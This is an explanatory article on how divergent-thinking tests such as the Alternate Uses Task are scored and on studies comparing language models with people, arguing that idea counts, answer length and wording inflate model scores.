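# Language Models and Humans on Divergent-Thinking Tests, and Why Counting Ideas Favours Models

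## What do divergent-thinking tests ask for, and what do their four scores measure?

Divergent-thinking tests ask for many different answers to a question with no single right one, such as what a person could do with a brick. Psychologists have used them since the 1950s to study creativity, and American schools use them to help choose pupils for gifted programmes. Scorers count the answers, sort them into categories, work out how unusual they are and note how much detail they contain. Since 2022 researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the results with people's. In many of these comparisons, the model scores higher than the average person. How much that means depends on what the scores measure. The simplest score, the number of answers, favours any person or model that can write a long list.

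### Convergent and divergent thinking

The tests rest on a distinction between divergent and convergent thinking that comes from the American psychologist J. P. Guilford. Kimball (1987), in *An Analysis of the Validity of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, traces most of the creativity research of the following decades to Guilford's 1950 speech as president of the American Psychological Association. Guilford later sorted mental abilities by the kind of operation they involve. Guilford and Hoepfner (1966), in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, define divergent production as generating new information from given information, with the emphasis on "variety and quantity of output from the same source". Convergent production aims at a single outcome, either the only right one or the one that convention accepts as best. One of their convergent tests asks people to put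 three events in the order that makes sense, while one of their divergent tests asks people to list uses for a brick. Quantity was part of Guilford's idea from the start, so a score that counts answers is consistent with it.

People often use both kinds of thinking on the same problem. For example, someone who has thought of twenty ways to fix a gate still has to pick one. Rawlings, Chetwynd-Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Divergent thinking is linked with convergent thinking; implications for models of creativity*, report that the two are linked.

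Creativity is a broader idea than either. According to Simonton's *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, by far the most common definition requires a creative thing to be both original and useful. A page of random letters is original but useless as a poem, so it doesn't qualify. Divergent-thinking tests emphasize originality much more than usefulness. Scorers discard answers that don't fit the question, which is a weak check on usefulness, but they seldom go further.

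### How people take the tests

In the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), the test-taker sees the name of a common object and lists unusual uses for it. In Guilford and Hoepfner's version, the test-taker is told the ordinary use of an object, such as a newspaper, and lists up to six others. Recent versions usually have a time limit but no limit on the number of uses. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) gave 151 American adults three minutes each for a fork and a rope. They asked for uses that people would find clever, unusual or funny, and told participants that silly ideas were welcome and that a few really good ideas were better than many uncreative ones. Participants typed about seven valid uses for each object. Instructions vary between studies, and a person told to list "as many as you can" is doing a different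 task from one told that quality comes first.

The Consequences Task gives people an improbable event instead of an object. Hubert and colleagues asked people to imagine that humans no longer needed sleep, or that they walked on their hands, and again allowed three minutes for each. An older prompt, listed by Guilford and Hoepfner, is a year in which no babies are born. Guilford and Hoepfner counted obvious consequences towards fluency and remote ones (distant in time, place or the chain of events) towards a separate ability to produce unusual or clever responses, so the distinction between having many ideas and having surprising ones is about as old as the tests.

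E. Paul Torrance, an American education researcher, built the best-known commercial set, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT), in the 1960s. Kimball reprints the early booklets and manuals. The verbal booklet has seven activities. Test-takers write questions about a picture, guess what caused the events in it, guess what the consequences will be, improve a stuffed toy elephant, list unusual uses for cardboard boxes, ask unusual questions about the boxes, and "just suppose" that clouds had strings hanging down to earth. The elephant and the uses for boxes get ten minutes each, and the later activities get five each. The figural booklet has three ten-minute drawing tasks, in which people make pictures from a curved shape, some unfinished figures and pairs of straight lines. A catalogue entry, the University of Plymouth's *Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, lists the total time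 as 45 minutes for the verbal form and 30 for the figural.

Torrance wanted the session to feel like a game, and told examiners to avoid the word "test" in front of pupils. But he was strict about timing, and an examiner who allows more time can no longer use the published norms, the tables that show how a score compares with those of earlier test-takers of the same age or school grade. This makes the norms hard to apply to any test-taker that does not work against a clock. According to Scholastic Testing Service's *The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking and Gifted Education Products*, the current edition has six verbal exercises, scored for fluency, flexibility and originality. The figural form keeps fluency, originality and elaboration, drops flexibility, and adds scores for abstract titles and for resisting the urge to finish a drawing in the quickest way. Researchers who report "TTCT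 scores" may therefore mean different sets of scores.

In a newer test, the Divergent Association Task (DAT), people name ten nouns as different in meaning from one another as possible, and software computes how unrelated the words are.

### Scoring an answer sheet for a brick

Suppose someone has a few minutes to list uses for a brick and gives five answers. The table shows their scores under rules from Torrance's early verbal manual. The answers and percentages are invented.

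| Answer | Share of earlier test-takers who gave it | Fluency | Category | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 60% | 1 | Building | 0 | 0 |
| Build a barbecue | 3% | 1 | Building (again) | 1 | 0 |
| Prop a door open | 20% | 1 | Weight | 0 | 0 |
| Grind it up, mix it with oil and make red paint | Under 1% | 1 | Art material | 2 | 3 |
| Bricks are heavy | – | 0 | – | – | – |
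| **Total** | | **4** | **3 categories** | **3** | **3** |

*Fluency* is the number of valid answers. "Bricks are heavy" doesn't give a use for a brick, so the scorer strikes it out and four answers remain. Torrance's scorers also strike out impossible answers, such as turning a cardboard box into a live dog, but they would count turning it into a toy dog.

*Flexibility* is the number of different categories. The wall and the barbecue are both things to build, so they earn one point between them, and the sheet scores three. Another method, from Guilford and Hoepfner, counts how often consecutive answers switch category. This sheet has two switches, from barbecue to door and from door to paint. If the person had written the door between the wall and the barbecue, the sheet would have three switches but still three categories, so only the second method depends on the order of the answers.

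*Originality* measures how rare an answer is. Torrance counted how often each answer appeared in 500 completed tests. On his scale for the first verbal activity, which the table uses, an answer earns no points if at least 5% of people gave it, one point if 2% to 5% did, and two if it is rarer and goes beyond the obvious. Other researchers have human raters or software judge originality.

*Elaboration* measures how detailed an answer is. Torrance's scorers give a point for each detail beyond the bare idea. In the paint answer, the bare idea is making paint, and the grinding, the oil and the colour add a point each. Hubert and colleagues count words instead, which would give the paint answer about eleven and the wall answer three. Torrance made elaboration optional in the verbal tests because beginning scorers had trouble agreeing on it.

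A person can double their fluency score by listing ordinary things that people make with bricks, while adding little or nothing to originality. Removing "build a wall", the answer that almost everyone gives, lowers fluency from four to three. Originality and flexibility both stay at three, since the barbecue still represents building. Adding a house, a school, a chimney and a garden path to the original four answers doubles fluency to eight and leaves the other two scores unchanged, because these are all common answers about building. Raters or software might give each common answer a low originality mark instead of zero, but each would still add a full point to fluency.

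Fluency has the advantage that scorers hardly ever disagree about it. Torrance compared trained scorers with six classroom teachers who had only read the scoring guide. On the verbal tests, the teachers' fluency scores correlated with the trained scorers' at .99, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and their originality scores at .91. For one school secretary, the originality correlation was .76. Torrance attributed the weaker results to scorers who used their own idea of originality instead of the guide's.

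### What the scores predict in people

Psychologists treat these scores as signs of creative potential (what a person might be able to do), which they distinguish from creative achievement (what the person has done). *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a 2015 meta-analysis by da Costa and colleagues, which pooled the results of many earlier studies and found an average correlation of .27 between divergent thinking and other measures related to creativity. No other individual trait in the analysis had a higher average correlation. Squaring .27 gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common, about 7%.

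Much stronger claims are based on children Torrance tested in the late 1950s at two elementary schools and a high school in Minneapolis, whom researchers followed up as adults. One of these researchers, Jonathan Plucker, reanalysed the data in 1999. According to the psychology newsletter Beautiful Minds, the test scores explained just under half of the variation in adult creative achievement and contributed more than three times as much as IQ did. That would correspond to a correlation of nearly .7. A later follow-up, fifty years after the first tests, found a moderate correlation between scores and personal achievement but no such correlation with public achievement.

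The psychologist John Baer thinks even the better results prove little. In *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (2011), he points out that the former pupils reported their own achievements, and that many of the follow-up questions asked them to make lists, as the test had. Someone happy to write a lot for an examiner would do well on both. The same problem may affect Plucker's analysis, in which verbal scores predicted achievement well and figural scores did not. Plucker suggested that the achievement checklists might favour people who are good with words. Torrance himself had reported a correlation of only .06 between the verbal and figural tests, so they can hardly both measure one general creative ability. He advised against adding the separate scores into a single total, but schools and researchers often ignore this advice.

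Baer would prefer to compare test scores with creative work that experts have judged. In his own small study, 50 eighth-grade pupils took an unusual-uses test and also produced work in four fields. Their test scores correlated with the judged creativity of their stories at .34, the word problems they made up at .19, their equations at .09 and their poems at .08. Baer also cites a study by Han with 109 participants, in which two divergent-thinking tests did not predict creative performance in any of three fields. He admits that both studies are too small to settle the matter. His article began as one side of a public debate, and he says he did not set out to make a balanced case.

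A good score makes creative work somewhat more likely, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Opinion is still divided, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) calls divergent thinking a reliable indicator of real-world achievement. That seems too strong, because the high figure comes from one group of pupils and their self-reported achievements, while the pooled figure of .27 draws on many studies and the correlations with judged work are mostly lower still.

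### Language models as test-takers

All of this evidence comes from people, and it does not automatically apply to language models, which produce answers differently. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. They then tune it to follow instructions, in part by having people rate its answers and training it towards the kind they prefer. Hubert and colleagues describe GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, in roughly these terms. A model usually picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often, so the same question tends to get a different answer in a new session. Researchers call each session a run and often treat it as one test-taker. Hubert and colleagues, for example, compared 151 runs with 151 people. Haase and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same prompt could range from below average to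 original, so a single run is a poor guide to what a model can do.

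## How is originality scored, and do longer answers score higher?

Originality scores depend on the scoring method as well as the answers. Researchers use four main methods. They measure how rare an answer is, ask people to rate it, compute how far its meaning is from the object in the question, or have a language model predict how people would rate it. These methods only partly agree. Some also give longer answers higher scores, which complicates comparisons between models and people because models write far more words per idea unless researchers limit them.

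### Rarity within a sample

Torrance's scoring gives originality points for rare answers. To find the rare ones, a researcher collects many people's answers to one question, merges those that mean the same thing (such as "doorstop" and "prop a door open") and counts how many people gave each.

The score depends heavily on the sample. In a group of ten people, every answer comes from at least 10% of the group, so none can fall below the 5% at which Torrance's points begin. A model may also give the same unusual answer in many runs. Suppose it suggests making paint from a brick in half of them. Those runs all earn full points if the researcher uses a table of human answers in which fewer than 1% of people thought of paint, but they earn nothing if the researcher counts people and runs together, because paint is then a common answer. In pilot tests for *Best humans still outperform artificial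 intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) saw chatbots repeat themselves across sessions, so they limited each chatbot to 11 sessions.

Teachers who scored Torrance's tests agreed closely with his trained scorers on originality, but this shows only that both groups applied the rules in the same way. People who rated the same answers without a scoring table might not find the rare ones original. Rarity also doesn't measure usefulness, and some uses are rare because nobody would want them.

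### Ratings by people

Human raters read each answer, usually without knowing who wrote it, and mark it from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative). In a common method from Silvia and colleagues, they consider how uncommon the idea is, how remote it is from what people normally think of, and how clever it is. If the test asks for uses for a brick, "build a wall" would get a 1, while grinding the brick up for paint might get a 3 or a 4.

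Koivisto and Grassini had six people score the answers after brief training. The raters were told to put novelty above usefulness, and to give common uses a low score and confused or illogical answers a 1. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from .88 to .93 depending on the object, where 1 means perfect consistency. These figures are for the average of all six raters' scores, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. By the standard formula for the effect of averaging, the figure for a single rater would be only about .55 to .69, so a study with one or two raters needs to train them much more thoroughly.

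Ratings are also slow to collect. For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gathered 566,916 ideas from 12 models, far more than a panel of people could read.

Researchers can also ask people to rate usefulness. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reproduces a five-point scale, from 1 for impossible uses to 5 for uses that need no adaptation. A book used as a fishing float gets a 1 because it can't stay afloat. An object's ordinary use gets a 5, so ideas rated high for usefulness are often rated low for originality. Usefulness ratings can also miss differences in feasibility. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), human raters found models' ideas more original and more useful than people's, but less feasible.

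### Semantic distance

Semantic distance replaces the rater with arithmetic. Software represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers worked out from a very large collection of text, so that words which appear in similar contexts have similar lists. It then takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, known as their cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic distance is one minus the cosine:

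distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Let "brick" be (3, 4, 0), "wall" be (4, 3, 0) and "paint" be (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5².

- For brick and wall, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. The cosine is 24/25 = .96, and the distance is .04.
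- For brick and paint, they add up to 0 + 12 + 0 = 12. The cosine is 12/25 = .48, and the distance is .52.

Paint therefore counts as the more original answer. Distances in real studies tend to be larger than these. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of using a shovel to fling tennis balls for a dog. The angle between "shovel" and that answer is 68 degrees, so the cosine is .37 and the distance is .63.

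To score an answer of several words, the software first combines the words' vectors into one, for instance by multiplying them. Koivisto and Grassini did this after removing filler words such as "the", and averaged the results from five sets of vectors. Their participants' average distances correlated with their average human ratings at .55. Agreement on single answers is weaker, and Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of .20. Averages agree better with human ratings because errors on individual answers partly cancel out.

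Semantic distance does not measure whether an idea would work. "Democracy" is far from "brick", so it would score well as a use for a brick unless someone removed it. Hubert and colleagues, who scored originality by semantic distance alone, acknowledge that GPT-4's ideas could be much less feasible or appropriate than people's. Their results also show that scores depend heavily on the object. People's uses for a fork had the same average distance as GPT-4's uses for a rope, .79, so distances mean little unless they are compared within one object.

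### Language models trained on human ratings

The newest method further trains an existing language model to predict the ratings that people gave to a set of answers. The model can then score answers that were not in that set.

Ocsai, short for Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence, is the best-known scorer of this kind. Its developers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 27,217 rated AUT answers from nine data sets. According to the Open Creativity Scoring website, Ocsai's scores correlate with human ratings at up to .81, close to the agreement among human raters. The site now labels semantic distance "legacy" and recommends Ocsai for new work. A second scorer, CLAUS, was trained on 136,621 rated answers in 12 languages. Researchers can also skip the special training and give a general chatbot the same instructions as a human rater. Domanti and colleagues describe a comparison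 by Saretzki and colleagues in which Ocsai agreed most closely with human ratings of people's answers, followed by GPT-4 and then CLAUS. All three agreed with the human ratings better than semantic distance did.

These scorers predict ratings of originality, so they capture usefulness only as far as the raters took it into account. The .81 is also a best case. A scorer trained on short human answers may do worse on the long, polished ones that models often produce.

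### Length and wording

In the comparison by Hubert and colleagues, the uses GPT-4 suggested for objects averaged 15.45 words, while people's averaged 3.38. On the Consequences Task, the averages were 38.69 and 5.45. The researchers had GPT-4 give as many answers as the people did but did not limit answer length.

Extra words can raise semantic distance without improving the idea. Domanti and colleagues quote a chatbot's suggestion to use a shoe as a "Portable Zen Garden", with fine sand, tiny pebbles and a rake made from toothpicks. These details have little to do with shoes, so they can move the answer's vector away from the vector for "shoe". *A mad method to assess idea novelty* proposes scoring by maximum associative distance, which uses the most distant word in the answer. But a longer answer has more chances to contain a distant word, so this would not remove the advantage of longer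 answers.

Koivisto and Grassini told the chatbots to use no more than three words per answer because people typically wrote one to three, such as "cat playhouse" for a box. The chatbots still wrote "DIY" (do it yourself) more often, 14 times in 33 sessions compared with twice among 256 people. A DIY cat bed is the same idea as a cat bed, but the extra term increased the semantic distance. The researchers deleted "DIY", along with openings such as "make a" and "use as a". Without these deletions, the scores would partly reflect writing habits.

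Scorers trained on human ratings also tend to give longer answers higher scores. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each, and scored the ideas with the Open Creativity Scoring software. The number of characters in an idea correlated with its originality score at .35, so length is associated with about 12% of the variation in scores. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from about .1 to .4. The researchers had asked for a short description of each use, which added some of the length.

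To correct for length, Haase and colleagues fitted a line that predicts originality from the number of characters, then ranked the models by how far their ideas scored above or below it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the longest ideas, averaging 125 characters, and had the highest originality score. It still ranked first after the correction, while Qwen 3 235B Thinking, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from sixth to third. The researchers conclude that the leading models score high mainly because their ideas are better. That is reasonable for the ranking of models, but the study included no people, and a line fitted to models' ideas may not fit human answers of three or four words. The line also does not correct for style.

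Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, come closer to measuring how wordiness affects comparisons with people. They took answers from seven models, reworded them more concisely while keeping the main ideas, and compared both versions with answers from 30 people. They scored the answers automatically with Ocsai, CLAUS and two measures of semantic distance. They report the models' lead as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The median lead was 1.46 for the original wording and 0.80 for the reworded answers, so wording accounted for a little under half of it. The remaining lead is large by the usual standards of psychology, though a sample of 30 people is small.

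### Cutting answers down to the core idea

Two earlier experiments reviewed by Domanti and colleagues left it unclear how much of the models' advantage comes from detail. Tang and colleagues compared pairs of people with people who worked with ChatGPT. Ocsai rated the ChatGPT group's answers as more original, but human raters did not. The gap in Ocsai's scores shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for the number of characters. Arora and colleagues instead reduced each chatbot answer to its core idea, cutting the answer about the shoe to "Portable Zen Garden". Ocsai still scored the chatbots higher than the students.

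Domanti and colleagues tested both full answers and core ideas with several scorers. They reused answers and human ratings from their earlier study of semantic networks. In that study, 81 Italian psychology students had three minutes each to say aloud as many original uses as they could for a shoe and a fork, and an experimenter transcribed the recordings. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o the same instructions in 81 separate chats. The students gave 1,265 valid answers and ChatGPT-4o gave 3,548, for a total of 4,813.

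Two extensively trained raters, who did not know where the answers came from, scored their originality from 1 to 5. The raters' scores had an intraclass correlation of .93. Ocsai, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o then scored the same answers, with ChatGPT-4o using the human raters' instructions. The researchers converted all the scores to the same scale and, for each scorer separately, split the students into a more original and a less original half. Finally, they cut every answer down to its core idea and ran the three automatic scorers again. The table gives the average originality scores.

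| Scorer | Version | ChatGPT-4o's answers | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full answer | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| Ocsai | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Ocsai | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

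Human raters placed ChatGPT-4o between the more original and less original halves of the students. All three automatic scorers placed it above both halves when they scored the same full answers. When they scored only the core ideas, the more original students scored higher than ChatGPT-4o, although the difference was not statistically significant with Ocsai (p = .051). ChatGPT-4o's scores for its own answers changed the most, falling 1.43 points on a five-point scale to about the same level as its scores for the less original students.

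Most of Ocsai's preference for machine-written answers remained after this correction, although the paper's summary says that the scorers' preference disappeared. The more original students are, by construction, those whom a given scorer rated highly, and the researchers did not remove the weaker half of the ChatGPT-4o sessions. A fairer comparison is with all the students, whose average should lie roughly midway between those of the two halves. On that comparison, ChatGPT-4o's lead fell from about 0.21 to 0.14 in Ocsai's scores and from about 0.29 to nothing in CLAUS's. With ChatGPT-4o as the scorer, a lead of about 0.77 became a deficit of 0.35. The remaining lead in Ocsai's scores fits what Arora and colleagues found.

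The human ratings are a weak standard for checking these scores. About 94% of the ratings were exactly 2, so they could show only small differences between the groups. The few high ratings are more informative. Thirteen student answers and six from ChatGPT-4o scored between 4 and 5, about 1% of the students' answers and under 0.2% of ChatGPT-4o's. Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at .59 for the students' answers but only .28 for all answers combined. The narrow range of ratings probably explains some of the drop. Even so, Ocsai's published correlation of .81 is a poor guide to its accuracy on a mixture of human and machine answers like this one.

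The raters never scored the core ideas, so the study cannot show whether people also reward extra detail. Cutting an answer down may also remove something original. Reducing the miniature garden answer to its title, for example, removes the toothpick rake, which is arguably a cleverer idea than the garden itself. But Torrance's scoring already gives separate credit for elaboration, so an originality score that rises with every added detail counts elaboration twice.

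### Do model-based scorers favour machine-written text?

Domanti and colleagues call the automatic scorers' preference "self-preference", but only ChatGPT-4o was scoring its own answers. Ocsai and CLAUS use other models, so their scores could reflect a style that many models share, the length of the answers, or something in the ideas that human raters missed.

*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models score their own answers higher than those of other models. The researchers had four models write 300 uses for five objects, and then had each model score all of them. Some prompts asked for common uses and others for creative ones, and the researchers pressed the models further to get the most creative answers. No model favoured its own work. ChatGPT-4, for example, gave its own most creative uses an average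 of 3.2 out of 5, and gave 4.6 to those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts asked for uses five words long, which left little room for differences in length. But people wrote none of the answers, so the experiment could not detect a general preference for machine writing. People did not rate the answers either. The models' scores closely matched the order that the researchers expected from the prompts, which is a much easier test than matching human judgements.

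In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate 100 short stories by people and 100 by models, without saying who had written them. Human readers gave the machine stories 3.27 out of 5 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could be due to chance. The model rated the machine stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every one of them a 5 for creativity. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, while readers' creativity scores were more closely related to novelty, surprise and value. The model's surprise scores for the human stories had almost no relationship to the readers' scores.

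Stories are much longer than uses for a fork, so the size of this bias may not carry over to the AUT. But the link with elaboration matches the results for core ideas. It also fits *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), which finds that models generally judge creativity by a narrower set of standards than people do. Changing the procedure may help a little. In *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), one model extracts evidence from an answer before the final scoring. This reduced the correlation between an action plan's length and its mark for detail by 5.81% compared with direct scoring.

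Human ratings avoid having a model judge models, but length and style may influence people too. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), GPT-4.1 rewrote every human and machine idea in the same plain style, at about 100 words, before five trained people rated it. This makes the ideas similar in length and style, but a model that expands a brief human idea to 100 words may add details of its own. Koivisto and Grassini's three-word limit avoids that risk. Their six raters did not know that chatbots had written some of the answers and still rated the chatbots' answers higher on average, so long answers and biased software cannot explain all of the models' lead.

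## Do models beat the average person at listing uses for objects?

In a 2022 study, students scored higher for originality than GPT-3. Within two years, chatbots had outscored the average person in two larger studies. The models improved over that time, but researchers also changed the instructions, time limits and scoring, so the results don't form a single trend. Only the two larger studies had the models give about as many ideas as people did.

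### GPT-3 against Dutch students

Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, ran what they believed to be the first systematic psychological test of a language model's creativity. They already had AUT answers from 42 University of Amsterdam students, who had two minutes per object to type as many creative uses as they could for a book, a fork and a tin can. The researchers then gave GPT-3 the same objects in 144 runs, asking for nine or ten creative uses at a time.

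The researchers first ran two rounds of trials to find the GPT-3 version, prompt wording and settings that gave the most valid and most creative answers. In the prompt they chose, they explained that creative ideas strike people as clever, unusual or humorous, while the students got only a brief instruction. The researchers ask in their paper whether the comparison was fair.

They also tried to stop the judges from telling the two sources apart. They translated the students' Dutch answers into English, removed the numbering from GPT-3's lists and cut stock phrases such as "Use a fork to". Two trained judges then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise. After the researchers discarded invalid answers, 774 from the students and 781 from GPT-3 remained.

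The students scored higher than GPT-3 on originality and on semantic distance. They also scored higher on surprise, but that difference was borderline (p = .050). GPT-3 scored higher on usefulness, by about three times the students' margin on originality.

These results may have a single cause. In both groups, the more original answers tended to be less useful, with correlations of about −.6, so a model that mostly gives practical suggestions will score higher on usefulness and lower on originality. The paper prints one list of uses for a tin can from a student and one from GPT-3. The student's list includes a rattle, wallpaper and a reminder of Andy Warhol. GPT-3's includes a herb garden, a wind chime and a night light, all of which people already make from tin cans.

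The students' answers for the tin can also covered more categories relative to the number of answers. The researchers did not test flexibility on the other two objects. They describe the study as a pilot, with a small group of students and a translation that may have lost creative subtleties. They expected GPT-3 to catch up in time. In another small study, listed in an overview by Domanti and colleagues, 20 psychology students working in pairs gave more original and more varied answers than 10 chatbots, but the chatbots' answers were more detailed.

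### A hundred workers and five chatbots

*Artificial muses* (Haase and Hanel, 2023) found that people and chatbots did about equally well. In February 2023, the researchers compared 100 American workers, recruited and paid online, with ChatGPT and four less familiar chatbots (Alpa.ai, Copy.ai, Studio and YouChat). The people had three minutes per object to list as many uses as they could for a ball, a fork, a pair of trousers, a tyre and a toothbrush. The researchers asked each chatbot what it could do with the object, starting a new chat for each one, and then asked "What else?" up to three times. The question did not ask for unusual uses, so an ordinary one was a good reply.

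Six people rated the answers for originality without knowing who or what had written them. A language model trained on human ratings also scored them. Neither set of scores showed a reliable overall difference between people and chatbots.

This is weak evidence that the two were equal. Each chatbot had only one chat per object, so the researchers compared five chatbot scores with a hundred human ones. For the trousers they had only four chatbot scores, because Alpa.ai did not produce a use. With so few scores, only a very large difference would be statistically significant. The human raters gave people an average of 2.43 for the trousers and the chatbots 2.03. That gap is large by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.88) but far from significant (p = .34). People had the higher average rating for four of the five objects, significantly so for the fork, and the chatbots had the higher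 average only for the tyre. These results would also fit a modest human lead.

Haase and Hanel also counted how many people beat the highest-scoring of the five chatbots on each object. On average, about 33 of the 100 did.

The researchers added GPT-4 after finishing their main analysis, as OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. They scored its answers only with software, because the human raters would probably have known that a machine had written them. GPT-4 outscored the other five chatbots on every object except the ball, where it came second. On average, 9.4 of the 100 people scored higher than GPT-4, ranging from none for the tyre to 29 for the ball. Each count depends on a single GPT-4 chat. The prompt set no limit on length, which may have raised GPT-4's scores.

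The chatbots produced two to three times as many ideas as the people. This is little evidence of ability, because the chatbots' totals depended partly on how often the researchers asked "What else?". Haase and Hanel call their limit of three somewhat arbitrary and put little weight on the totals. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, later criticised the study for not controlling the number of ideas.

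### Thirty seconds per object

Koivisto and Grassini did control it. They used answers from 256 native English speakers aged 19 to 40, most of them living in Britain or the United States, who had taken the AUT online for £2. The objects were a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. People had 30 seconds for each object and were told that creative quality mattered more than quantity. In March and April 2023, the researchers gave the same objects to two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and to Copy.ai, a writing tool based on GPT-3. They tested each chatbot in 11 sessions, each covering all four objects.

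In pilot tests, the GPT-3.5 version always gave ten ideas when the prompt set no number, while people typically gave three. The researchers therefore used count matching, which means having a model give as many ideas as the people it is compared with. Over each chatbot's 11 sessions, they asked for three ideas four times, two ideas twice, four ideas twice, and one, five and six ideas once each. This roughly matched both the typical number of ideas people gave and the spread. They also limited each idea to three words. Copy.ai sometimes did not follow these limits, and the researchers had to restate how many ideas they wanted.

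In the study covered by MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* (2023), the researchers told the chatbots how many uses to give, and the 30-second limit mattered only for people. The article wrongly reported that the chatbots had to give as many uses as possible in that time.

The table shows the results, averaged over the four objects. The brackets give the lowest and highest scores of any one person or chatbot session.

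| Score | Chatbots (33 sessions) | People (256) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, average of all ideas | 2.91 (2.21–3.69) | 2.47 (1.00–3.56) |
| Human rating, best idea for each object | 3.61 (2.71–4.63) | 3.18 (1.00–4.25) |
| Semantic distance, average of all ideas | .95 (.90–1.01) | .91 (.69–1.03) |
| Semantic distance, best idea for each object | 1.01 (.90–1.04) | .98 (.69–1.06) |

The chatbots had higher averages than people on all four measures. Their lead in the average rating was 0.44 points on a five-point scale. People's scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.47, so the average chatbot session scored nearly one standard deviation above the average person. If people's scores followed a bell curve, the average session would score higher than about four people in five.

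GPT-4 accounted for much of this lead. When the researchers compared each chatbot with people separately, only GPT-4's ratings were reliably higher, and it had no clear advantage for the pencil. With only 11 sessions per chatbot, the study could easily have missed smaller leads for the other two. Semantic distance did not distinguish GPT-4 from the other chatbots, so the raters may have noticed something that the software did not detect. The raters preferred GPT-4's idea of using a box as a "cat amusement park" to the "cat playhouse" suggested by GPT-3.5 and one of the people.

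People also did very poorly more often than chatbots. In 7% of trials (one person's attempt at one object), even the person's best idea had an average rating below 2, which never happened with a chatbot. Koivisto and Grassini suggest that some people lost track of the goal, could not get past the obvious uses or lacked motivation.

Some people may also have run out of time. The raters gave missing answers a 1, and 14 people wrote nothing, or nothing the researchers could understand, for at least one object. The low scores came from only about 70 trials (7%), so blank answers could make up a noticeable share of them. But they do not explain the whole difference, because the chatbots still led when the researchers left out the lowest-scoring people.

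The results only partly support the claim in the paper's title that the best humans still outperform AI. On individual objects, a person nearly always had the top score. The main exception in the ratings was the box, for which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had an idea rated 4.83, compared with 4.67 for the best human idea. But across all four objects, as the table shows, the highest-rated chatbot session beat the highest-rated person, both on average and for best ideas. The top person scored slightly higher than the top chatbot session only on semantic distance. There were nearly eight times as many people as chatbot sessions, which gave people more chances to produce an exceptional score.

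*Author Correction* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2024) fixed a coding error in the analysis of the best ideas. After adjusting for the number of ideas, the correction reduced the chatbots' lead in best-idea ratings from 0.45 to 0.40 points.

### GPT-4 matched to people one by one

Hubert and colleagues matched the counts more exactly. For both the AUT and the Consequences Task, they paired each of their 151 American participants with one run of GPT-4 and told the model to give as many ideas as that person had. For example, participant 52 gave six valid answers, so they asked for six in run 52.

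The instructions were otherwise similar, but people had three minutes per question, while GPT-4 had no time limit. GPT-4's AUT prompt omitted the advice that a few really good ideas are better than many uncreative ones, since the model could not choose how many to give. On the Consequences Task, the researchers told people to keep thinking for the full three minutes, and they asked GPT-4 an extra question about what problems the situation might create. That question may have steered the model towards drawbacks, while people were free to list any consequence.

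The table gives the average number of ideas and the average semantic distance for each question.

| Question | Ideas per person | Ideas per GPT-4 run | Distance, people | Distance, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a fork | 6.82 | 6.87 | .79 | .84 |
| Uses for a rope | 7.06 | 7.13 | .68 | .79 |
| Humans no longer need sleep | 5.98 | 5.72 | .67 | .71 |
| Humans walk on their hands | 5.44 | 5.27 | .67 | .73 |

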